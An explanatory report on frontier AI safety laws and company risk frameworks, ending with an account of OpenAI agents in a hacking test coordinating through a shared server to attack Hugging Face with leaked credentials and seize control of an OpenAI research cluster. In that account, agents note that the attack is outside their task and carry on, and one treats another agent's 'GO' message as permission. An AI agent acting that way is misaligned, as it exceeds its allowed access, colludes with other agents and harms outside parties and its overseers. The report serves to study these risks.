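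New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it too requires the harm to come from a single incident. One difference is that in New York, a model's escape from control counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This makes the definition partly circular, since catastrophic risk is the term it is meant to define.

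Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Illinois goes furthest on outside checks because it requires independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York does. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that a draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not. From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor each year, give it unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of its report. The auditor checks whether the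 company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The audit provisions do not require the auditor to say whether the framework leaves out an important risk.

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary; published July 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
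| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same as California | Same as California |
| Must it be one incident? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Signatories must assess it | Not a named route | Not a named route | Not a named route |

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomous models. Each category had its own scale from low to critical. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), by Andrew Maynard, who studies how institutions handle risk, describes what later happened to the persuasion category.

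OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying it did not fit the framework's criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for this danger before release. It would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service, and watch for violations once people were using a model.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that OpenAI's decision ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against manipulated media, called the decision a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. But an anonymous safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI found the change reasonable, arguing that manipulation is hard to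 evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

OpenAI brought persuasion back on 28 May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code. The document covers the Code's four specified risks. But OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so persuasion remains outside the framework that OpenAI wrote for its own purposes.

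The new document describes three tiers of increasing danger for every category except manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", a label it also gives to most of the loss-of-control tiers. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but readers cannot tell what level of manipulation would be unacceptable. The document is a public summary, so the version that OpenAI gave to European regulators may contain more.

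Nuclear weapons are a similar case. OpenAI does not track them in its Preparedness Framework, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes them under CBRN. But the two higher CBRN tiers, which describe serious help with weapons, mention only biological and chemical threats. In both cases, OpenAI added the legally required heading before it had a way to measure the risk.

Maynard credits regulators in California and the EU with the return of persuasion as a covered risk. The EU is mainly responsible for adding manipulation, because nothing in SB 53 covers it. OpenAI's definition of manipulation uses the phrase "strategic distortion", which also appears in the EU's Code. California's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's definition of loss of control, which includes murder, assault, extortion and theft.

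California's law could still make it harder for OpenAI to drop manipulation again. OpenAI has designated the new document as its framework under SB 53, so it would have to publish a justification for any material change to it. That duty would probably not apply to changes in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gave reasons when it removed persuasion in 2025, but no such law required it to at the time.

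### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in particular high-stakes settings. The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and be likely to add harm on a severe scale.

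Google's threshold is narrower than the EU's definition. A model that wrote thousands of misleading social media posts might distort public opinion without meeting the threshold, because the people reading the posts would never interact with the model. But the threshold does describe a level of ability at which Google must respond, and OpenAI has no equivalent.

Flynn and colleagues attribute the addition to Google DeepMind's research into how AI manipulates people. But the EU had published the Code two months earlier, and Google, as a signatory, would have had to assess manipulation anyway. It is therefore unclear from the timing what Google would have done without the law.

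OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for manipulation in their own policies, but both have signed the Code and must therefore assess the risk of manipulation for any model it covers.

### How persuasive are current models?

Researchers can measure persuasion by comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

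The donation result is the more worrying of the two because it concerns people's actions rather than just their reported opinions. It does not show that a model could swing an election, because a campaign also has to reach voters and hold their attention while its opponents, who may have the same tools, argue back.

Persuasive ability also has good uses. Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell University and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A developer that treated persuasiveness as dangerous in itself might restrict a model that was good at correcting false beliefs. Step-by-step help for a novice with biological weapons, by contrast, has few innocent uses.

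A model's persuasiveness can now be measured, but developers lack an accepted account of how a given amount of persuasion leads to severe harm, so they have no principled place to put a threshold.

### Maynard's four filters

Maynard uses the persuasion case to explain more generally how risks drop out of company frameworks. He compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four filters that determine which risks tend to stay on the lists companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the risks left out "orphan risks". He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the list a company chooses and the list regulators choose for it.

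Maynard's paper is a preprint. Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 produced an earlier version over two days, with intensive feedback from Maynard, and he then rewrote it over three days without the model. Anthropic is one of the companies the paper examines.

OpenAI's published criteria include measurability and severity, so those two filters are easy to confirm there. An influence campaign that changed the result of an election might kill nobody and destroy no property. In that case it would not be a severe harm by OpenAI's definition, however important the election was.

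Maynard points out that once OpenAI had moved persuasion from its safety framework to its usage policies, there were no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance and no public record of successive versions. An auditor would have had little to compare the company's conduct against. But these gaps resulted from the move, so they do not show that OpenAI removed persuasion because it was hard to audit.

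The evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion for competitive reasons is weaker still. Etzioni wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue, and testing before release can delay a product, which may have made persuasion easier to drop. But OpenAI kept cyberattacks in its framework, even though this led it to pause some of its work on Astra. A company that only wanted to avoid expense would have had more reason to drop cybersecurity.

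Google also does not fit the theory neatly. It faces much the same competition and the same measurement difficulties as other developers, yet it set a threshold for manipulation. The filters seem to describe a tendency that a company can resist, perhaps with some pressure from regulators.

A developer's own list can also give a risk more weight than the law does. OpenAI gives AI self-improvement its own Tracked Category. The EU Code includes it only as a possible source of other risks, chiefly loss of control, and SB 53 has no provision that would cover it. A company that followed only the legal lists could pay less attention to AI self-improvement than OpenAI does now.

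### Monitoring after release or testing before it

OpenAI explains its treatment of manipulation differently, saying that measures such as monitoring after release address many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. If this is right, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because a framework based on testing models was poorly suited to it.

An influence operation depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whom they reach. Testing the model reveals none of this, but a company that monitors its service might notice hundreds of accounts producing the same political message. Monitoring can also distinguish a propaganda campaign from a teacher's lesson on rhetoric, even if both rely on the same ability.

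But monitoring fails if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because others can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they use it. Monitoring can also catch misuse too late. If a company discovers a campaign the week after an election, closing the accounts won't undo any effect on the vote.

The argument is also compatible with using both methods. OpenAI tests its models for cyber abilities before release and monitors their use afterwards, although the damage from a cyberattack likewise depends on the attacker and the target. Tests of persuasion could show how closely the company needs to monitor a new model, even if they could not predict any particular campaign.

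Signatories to the EU Code commit to evaluating the model, estimating the risk and monitoring the model on the market for each systemic risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. They must usually also bring in independent evaluators. The evaluations may measure a model's effects as well as its abilities, so they could include experiments with human participants, such as those run by Hackenburg and colleagues.

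OpenAI's explanation is therefore a sound reason to rely heavily on monitoring, but a weaker reason to have no threshold. It also overlaps with Maynard's account. OpenAI's criteria include only risks that it can measure by testing a model's abilities, so they were always likely to exclude a danger that depends mostly on how people use the model.

### Harm without a single incident

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislature widened the final version by lowering the number to 50, but narrowed it by counting only harm from a single incident. New York and Illinois adopted the same wording.

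The change matters most for harms that accumulate. For example, a model acting without supervision might trick ten million people into paying $200 each, for a total of $2 billion. Theft by false pretences is one of the named routes, but a court might have to decide whether ten million small frauds make up one incident. The earlier wording would have settled that question, because the frauds are plainly a scheme.

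If sixty people in different towns died over a year after following a model's bad advice about medicines, the toll would exceed California's threshold. But each death would be a separate incident, and the definition requires the deaths to come from a single one. Even a single incident with that toll would fall outside the definition, because bad advice is not one of the routes it names.

The states' rules on reporting incidents have a lower threshold. For example, a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person. But most reportable events involve loss of control, stolen or altered weights, or a model that deceives its developer, and an ordinary error that kills users one at a time fits none of these categories.

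The EU Code would do more in this case. A signatory must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was directly or indirectly involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within fifteen. Its reports must also describe any relevant patterns it finds by monitoring the model after release. Sixty reports could reveal the problem if the company learned of the deaths and of its model's part in them.

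Even the EU's rules have difficulty covering harms that involve no identifiable incident. The Code lists public mental health among its examples, so a signatory could decide that a companion chatbot's effect on loneliness is a systemic risk. But the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. If an older, cheaper model made its users just as lonely, a company could argue that the risk does not qualify.

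Other rules in the AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) objects that the Act's rules for high-risk election systems apply only to systems "intended" to influence a vote. Intent is hard to prove for a system with many uses, so tools for targeting voters or making deepfakes could escape those rules. It is especially hard to prove for a general-purpose model, because the developer need not intend any particular use.

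California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can recommend changes to any part of that state's law, in a report first due by January 2029.

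## How do developers look for risks that nobody has listed yet?

Developers look for unlisted risks by reviewing catalogues of known AI harms, consulting experts, imagining scenarios, running free-form tests and studying data about how people use their models. Their safety frameworks commit them to very little of this. OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep searching for unknown kinds of catastrophe, but its second framework no longer emphasises the search. Google and Anthropic make looser promises. The EU's Code of Practice sets out a more definite procedure but leaves the final choice of extra risks to the developer.

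### Catalogues and experts

Safety engineers call this stage risk identification. Ziosi and colleagues describe two ways to do it. A company can work from risks others have documented, or ask experts and other people with a stake in the system open-ended questions.

A taxonomy is a catalogue of documented harms, sorted by type. Several public ones cover AI, including the AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas. A team can go through the entries, ask whether its model could contribute to each harm, and record the answers in a risk register. A good register also includes the team's assumptions and methods, and a history of changes so an auditor can see when a risk was removed.

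Catalogues help people notice harms outside their own field. Security engineers, for example, might not consider that a model could rank job applicants unfairly until they read the entry on discrimination. But a good catalogue takes a long time to build, and a long list can look complete even though it leaves out harms that nobody has described yet.

Consulting people can reveal risks that are not on existing lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) includes users and affected communities among the people to consult, alongside specialists. Older industries have developed ways to structure these discussions. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a group applies a fixed set of words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each part of a system and asks what would happen if that part departed from its design.

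Suppose the system is an AI agent that books hospital appointments. "No" might mean that it tells a patient it has made a booking when it hasn't. "More" might mean that it books three slots for every patient to be sure of getting one, until every clinic in the city looks full. The agent needs no dangerous ability to do either, so a test of dangerous abilities would not reveal these problems.

The method works less well on a general-purpose model, which has too many uses for a group to check each one. Fishbone analysis, another technique that Ziosi and colleagues describe, starts with a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes. It can help when a situation is very uncertain, but it is poorly suited to feedback, as when rival companies each cut their safety work because the others have. A recent adaptation for AI replaces the parts of a machine with aspects of a model, such as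 its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and its affordances (the opportunities its setting gives it, like access to a company's email).

In the risk identification step of version 3.1 of its framework, Google uses its own taxonomies, its specialists and outside research to consider a wide range of possible risks. It considers what a model can do, what it tends to do, and its affordances. It then decides which of the risks could be significant or severe. Many companies pay less systematic attention to affordances, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

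Google sets no timetable for its ongoing search for new risk domains, and its description of the search does not list the risks it considered and rejected. If its four domains stay the same for another year, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Google searched thoroughly and found nothing or barely searched.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A team that uses scenario analysis starts with a change, such as a model that can run a small business on its own, and works out what might follow. The team can extend current trends to cover the near future, but it has to invent credible situations for the more distant future. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has produced AI scenarios that range from the effects of gradual adoption to global catastrophe.

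Scenario analysis suits structural risk well because a scenario can include competitors, governments and millions of users. But a vivid scenario is not evidence that its events are likely. Timing is also a problem. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many harms appear only after other firms have built the model into their products.

Forecasting is a narrower exercise. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safety and security measures. A forecaster can estimate when models will cross an existing threshold but cannot easily forecast a danger that has no threshold. Forecasts can still help a company look for unlisted risks. If models seem likely by next year to work for weeks without supervision, the company can ask now what could go wrong during those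 weeks.

OpenAI argued that a short list of risk categories might catch some dangers that nobody had foreseen. It described its first four categories as an attempt at the minimal set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. Because a tripwire doesn't have to name a specific disaster, a model that could break into a dam's controls would cross the cybersecurity threshold even if nobody at OpenAI had ever thought about dams.

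The argument holds only when an unforeseen disaster requires one of the listed abilities. It does not cover harm that requires no unusual ability, such as the overbooked clinics, or harm that depends on an ability nobody thought to list. OpenAI itself described its list as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

### Open-ended red teaming

Red teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it behave harmfully. In open-ended red teaming, testers have no particular danger in mind.

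A developer chooses testers and gives them time and access to the model. The testers try unusual tasks, tools and lines of conversation, and investigate anything odd. Someone then has to decide whether a strange result is harmless or a sign of a new danger. If it is a danger, the developer works out how it could lead to harm and writes a test for it, so that testers don't have to find it by chance again in the next model.

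A developer may find a new domain of risk or a new route to harm within an existing one. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a model that can take in much more text at once. This ability might make the model better at tasks for which it has seen no examples, which could change the danger it poses in biology or cybersecurity without adding a domain to the framework.

Companies' safety frameworks often omit the last step, which is to require the company to revise its threat models when testers discover a new risk. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve companies' frameworks for a commitment to update threat models with red-team findings. NVIDIA scored 10 per cent and the other eleven companies scored zero.

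A company's own staff can test a model early and often, but they may share the assumptions of the people who built it. Outsiders bring other kinds of expertise, though what they find depends heavily on their access. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs find fewer risks. Testers may need access to training data, deployment information or the model's inner workings to interpret its behaviour reliably. Companies worry that this access could expose trade secrets or make a model easier to steal.

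Outsiders also need independence from developers. In many early audits that companies described as external, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. These conditions can favour quick, quantitative methods over slow studies of how people use a system. This is a particular problem for open-ended searches, because a slow study may be the one that finds a risk nobody expected. Suggested remedies include pooled funding for audits, a legal right to publish critical findings, and protection from lawsuits for researchers who test models in good faith.

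Even independent testers with full access can't find everything, because a few dozen people working for a few weeks can't reproduce harm that takes a year to develop or depends on millions of users. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most assessments still examine one model in isolation, and few involve a representative number of human participants.

### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the five main elements of its 2023 framework. The company promised to run a continual process to identify, analyse and track categories of catastrophic risk that were still unknown. It would keep assessing whether to add new categories to its list and how to define levels of danger for them. Its Preparedness team would monitor and forecast risks and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which would oversee the assessment of overall risk.

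The company planned to draw on new research and on misuse it had observed. It also wanted to "go deep" on its four tracked categories while keeping a broad view of everything else, but these aims compete for the same people. A researcher who spends a month improving a biology test produces a result the company can use in its next release decision, while a month spent searching for unknown dangers may produce nothing, even if the search is done well.

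The second version of OpenAI's framework, published in 2025, dropped the emphasis on this search. Stelling and colleagues list this and the removal of safety drills among the changes that lowered OpenAI's score. The new version's Research Categories contain dangers that OpenAI had already named, so they do not replace the search.

OpenAI may still look for unknown risks internally, but outsiders can no longer cite a prominent promise to do so when asking for the results. The original promise was also limited to catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have kept it in full and still missed a slow or moderate harm.

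### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 10 per cent for barely acknowledging a practice and 50 per cent for addressing it moderately well. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked every score for consistency.

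The median overall score was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The table gives the overall scores, the scores for identifying risks, and the scores on two criteria for unknown risks, which are open-ended red teaming before release and finding and responding to new risks afterwards.

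| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Unknown risks, before release | New risks, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
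| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% | 25% |

A company's score on unknown risks before release is based 70 per cent on its own open-ended red teaming and 30 per cent on testing by outsiders. To score well, the company must commit to a process dedicated to finding such risks, describe the testers' expertise, time, resources and access, and explain why these are adequate.

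Amazon scored highest on this criterion, with only 10 per cent. It described its internal and external red teamers as "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Stelling and colleagues took this as a sign that Amazon knows testers can discover new things, but not as a commitment to look for new kinds of risk. They gave it 10 per cent for internal testing, which makes up 70 per cent of the score, and 10 per cent for external testing, which makes up the rest. G42 and NVIDIA also got 10 per cent for internal testing but nothing for external testing, so each scored 7 per cent overall.

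This criterion makes up a fifth of the score for identifying risks, while coverage of known risks and modelling of how they could lead to harm make up two-fifths each. Before rounding, Amazon scored 12.5 per cent for coverage, 10 per cent for this criterion and 10.5 per cent for modelling, which gives a weighted total of 11.2 per cent for identifying risks. The average of this and its scores under the other three headings (16, 23 and 21 per cent) is its overall score of 18 per cent.

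How a company handles unknown risks has little effect on its overall ranking. Searching for them before release accounts for 5 of the 100 points, and responding to new risks after release for just over 1. A company could promise nothing under either criterion and still, in principle, score more than 90 per cent.

The researchers graded documents, so a low score does not prove that a company is doing nothing. Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but got no credit because its framework did not mention the practice and the researchers could not tell whether it had continued. Companies can also fail to do what their frameworks promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them.

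The scores also don't measure how well a process works. A company could commit to red teaming and then choose testers who are unlikely to find anything. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework and G42 came third. Some of the documents have since changed. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026.

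### What companies learn after release

Most of the frameworks include some commitment on new risks after release, but only three scored above zero for searching for them before release. Meta scored highest by a wide margin because it had a process for adding "entirely novel risk domains" to its threat modelling, prompted by events outside the model as well as by tests. Cohere scored 50 per cent for its process for finding new risks but zero for acting on what it found, so its combined score is 25 per cent.

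Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of information a company can use at this stage. Integration data cover where firms have built a model into their products, by sector and country. Usage data, drawn from activity logs and user feedback, cover how people interact with those products. Impact data, drawn from incident reports and field studies, cover actual harm and wider social effects.

Data on how people use AI models is incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure across the industry is limited. When another firm runs a product built on a model, the model's developer may see only part of what happens in it. Collecting more data would help developers find unlisted risks, but people may have good reasons for not wanting a company to study their conversations.

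Emotional reliance on chatbots is one risk that became apparent through use. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

A conventional test before release could easily miss harmful reliance on a chatbot, because reliance develops over many conversations and a single warm reply looks harmless. It may also affect only a small share of users. If it affected one user in a thousand, a trial with 200 volunteers would probably include none of them, but a service with 100 million users would have 100,000.

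Measuring reliance on a chatbot is difficult even with access to real conversations. A company has to decide which signs count, such as a user cancelling plans with friends to keep talking to the chatbot, and then look for them in a sample. A stricter definition will produce a lower figure. The conversations are also weak evidence of cause and effect, because someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day may do so because they were already lonely. A study that followed people over time, some with a chatbot and some without, could separate cause from effect, but it would take months.

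OpenAI can now test each new model for emotional reliance among users, a danger it once had no routine test for. But discovering a risk and testing for it do not automatically bring it into the company's Preparedness Framework. Emotional reliance is not a Tracked Category, so the framework sets no level of reliance at which OpenAI would have to delay a release.

Google's framework shows how companies can fail to plan for finding unlisted risks. Google says it tries to learn from monitoring its released models, including from how it handles incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". A harm outside the four domains might reach another team at Google, but the framework does not explain how that team's findings would lead Google to add a fifth.

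### Why past incidents are a poor guide

Companies can also learn from accidents. A team that reviews an incident works out what happened and why the safeguards failed, then checks whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, also let developers learn from each other's failures.

These collections depend largely on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may contain the events that attracted the most public attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. For example, a chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably make the news, but a model that gives slightly wrong advice to thousands of small businesses may not, because each owner sees only one mistake and may never trace it to the model.

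Better reporting would reduce this bias, but it would not help with events that have no precedent. A harm may be missing from the record because it is impossible, or because the conditions for it have not yet existed. In 2023, nobody could have estimated the likelihood of an event like the Hugging Face breach by counting past incidents, because models could not yet work unsupervised for days. Developers can now test for a repeat of that breach, but they may learn little from it about the first accident of some other kind.

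Aviation has the same problem to a lesser degree. This year's aircraft are much like last year's and fly similar routes, so past accidents are a reasonable guide to future ones. But AI models gain new abilities every few months, and people keep finding new uses for them, so the record of past incidents is least informative about the newest models, which are the ones that frontier frameworks cover.

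Ziosi and colleagues list how developers could systematically identify events with no historical precedent as an open problem in AI risk management. They classify it as a challenge to established risk management, not as a failure by companies to apply an agreed method. They do not propose a solution, which was outside the aim of their paper. Scenario analysis and open-ended red teaming can both identify risks that have no precedent, but neither can show that no risks have been missed.

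### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that tests chosen in advance may miss emerging risks. At the time, it responded by requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, instead of relying on a fixed set of tests. Staff gained more freedom in how they assessed a known danger, but the thresholds still determined which dangers they assessed.

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its policy, each report covers all the company's models that are available to the public at the time. For each threat model, Anthropic must give its evidence, describe its safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must also assess the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and review its previous decisions, including any departures from the safeguards it had described.

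Company experts write the report, and a separate group of staff looks for gaps and weak reasoning in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which provides some oversight from outside the board.

Anthropic's policy does not require a search for new threat models. Its reports must cover the dangers that already have thresholds, and Anthropic decides whether to add others. Preparing a report could still expose an unlisted risk, because someone who has to judge the total danger from all of the company's models may notice a problem that the individual tests miss. Anthropic also has to explain how it chose its threat models, so critics can question that choice.

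The rules for unreleased models have a similar limit. A report must cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally if it poses significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic defines these as risks "arising from the capability thresholds". An internal model with an entirely new kind of danger might not qualify, unless Anthropic was using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which always qualifies a model for inclusion.

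Anthropic says it will work towards regular, public review of the reports by outsiders. Under version 3.0, a review is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

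Reviewers need experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic must send them a nearly unredacted version of the report within a week of giving it to its board, and will ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce risk and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. They can publish anything except confidential information.

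A reviewer could tell the public that Anthropic had missed an important risk, although Anthropic's policy does not specifically ask for this. The conditions for a mandatory review are a bigger obstacle, because they depend on how much a model speeds up AI research and how much Anthropic redacts. A new danger from a model that was poor at AI research would not trigger a review. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

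Anthropic also plans to have outsiders check about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. This check does not cover whether the company's assessment of risk was right.

### The procedure under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four they must always assess. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company's own framework could cover this. METR wrote the example for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code, but warns that it may not follow the Code in every respect.

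The imaginary developer first lists possible risks in the areas that the AI Act mentions, such as public health and fundamental rights. It uses general information about AI, data from monitoring its models on the market, reports of serious incidents, and information from regulators and research institutes. It then decides which of these risks to analyse alongside the four named risks, using criteria close to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The criteria include how quickly a harm could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether it could set off other harms.

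The developer must consider the model's tendencies and affordances as well as its capabilities. The tendencies include unreliability, bias, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems, and the affordances include the number of users and a lack of oversight. METR also builds open-ended testing into the developer's evaluations to find unexpected behaviour, which is close to what Stelling and colleagues were looking for.

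The developer defines tiers of danger for each risk it selects, including at least one tier beyond what its current models can do, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. Its model cards list the risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one. Google's framework, by comparison, describes the search for risks but does not list the rejected ones.

Emotional reliance would be a good test of this procedure. The risk might not qualify if older models also caused it, as with a companion chatbot's effect on loneliness, but the large number of users would be a reason to select it. A developer that selected the risk would have to describe a level of reliance worse than any its current models cause and decide in advance how to respond if a new model reached that level.

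The developer could also decide that reliance was not a systemic risk, if it gave its reasons. METR's example contains no formula for weighing a slow harm to many people against a sudden harm to a few, so two companies with the same data could decide differently.

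## What can AI agents do that tests of single models miss?

AI agents can break rules that capability tests don't cover, do so long before release, and achieve together what one agent could not. OpenAI's agents did all three in July 2026, when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's framework tracked those skills but had no domain for what a large group of agents might do with them.

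### What a capability test leaves out

An AI agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes a series of actions towards a goal. In a typical capability test, an agent attempts a set of tasks and the testers record how often it succeeds.

A test like this measures what a model can do when asked, but reveals little about what it tends to do unprompted. To study those tendencies, testers have to give a model the chance to break a rule and count how often it does.

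How often a model attacks computer systems depends heavily on the setting. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often these attacks happen while a model works on hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A developer that tested only the customer version might see almost no attacks, even if research copies of the same model attacked far more often.

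The timing of tests also matters, because by the time a developer tests a model for release, the model has already attempted huge numbers of training tasks. Testers also switch off some safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Testing a dangerous ability can therefore be one of the riskiest things a developer does with a model.

Small tests can also miss rare behaviour that appears when agents run at scale. Suppose an agent tries to contact other agents in one of every 1,000 runs. A test of 100 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing this, but 20,000 runs would produce about 20 attempts. Any agent that then came across the messages would be in a situation that the small test never included.

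### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and could install software only through a shared internal server. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking.

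The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because the target program can't be broken into through the specified flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

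On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another on the shared server. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

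The agents organised themselves quickly. About ten hours after the board appeared, an agent with a large computing budget took over from the agent that had started it and began assigning jobs to others. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or asking others to wait. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

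On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The attack grew the next day, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

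Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then carried on. A few refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated that message as permission. Tested alone, the same model might have stopped there, and the testers would have recorded a safe result.

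### What the agents were trying to do

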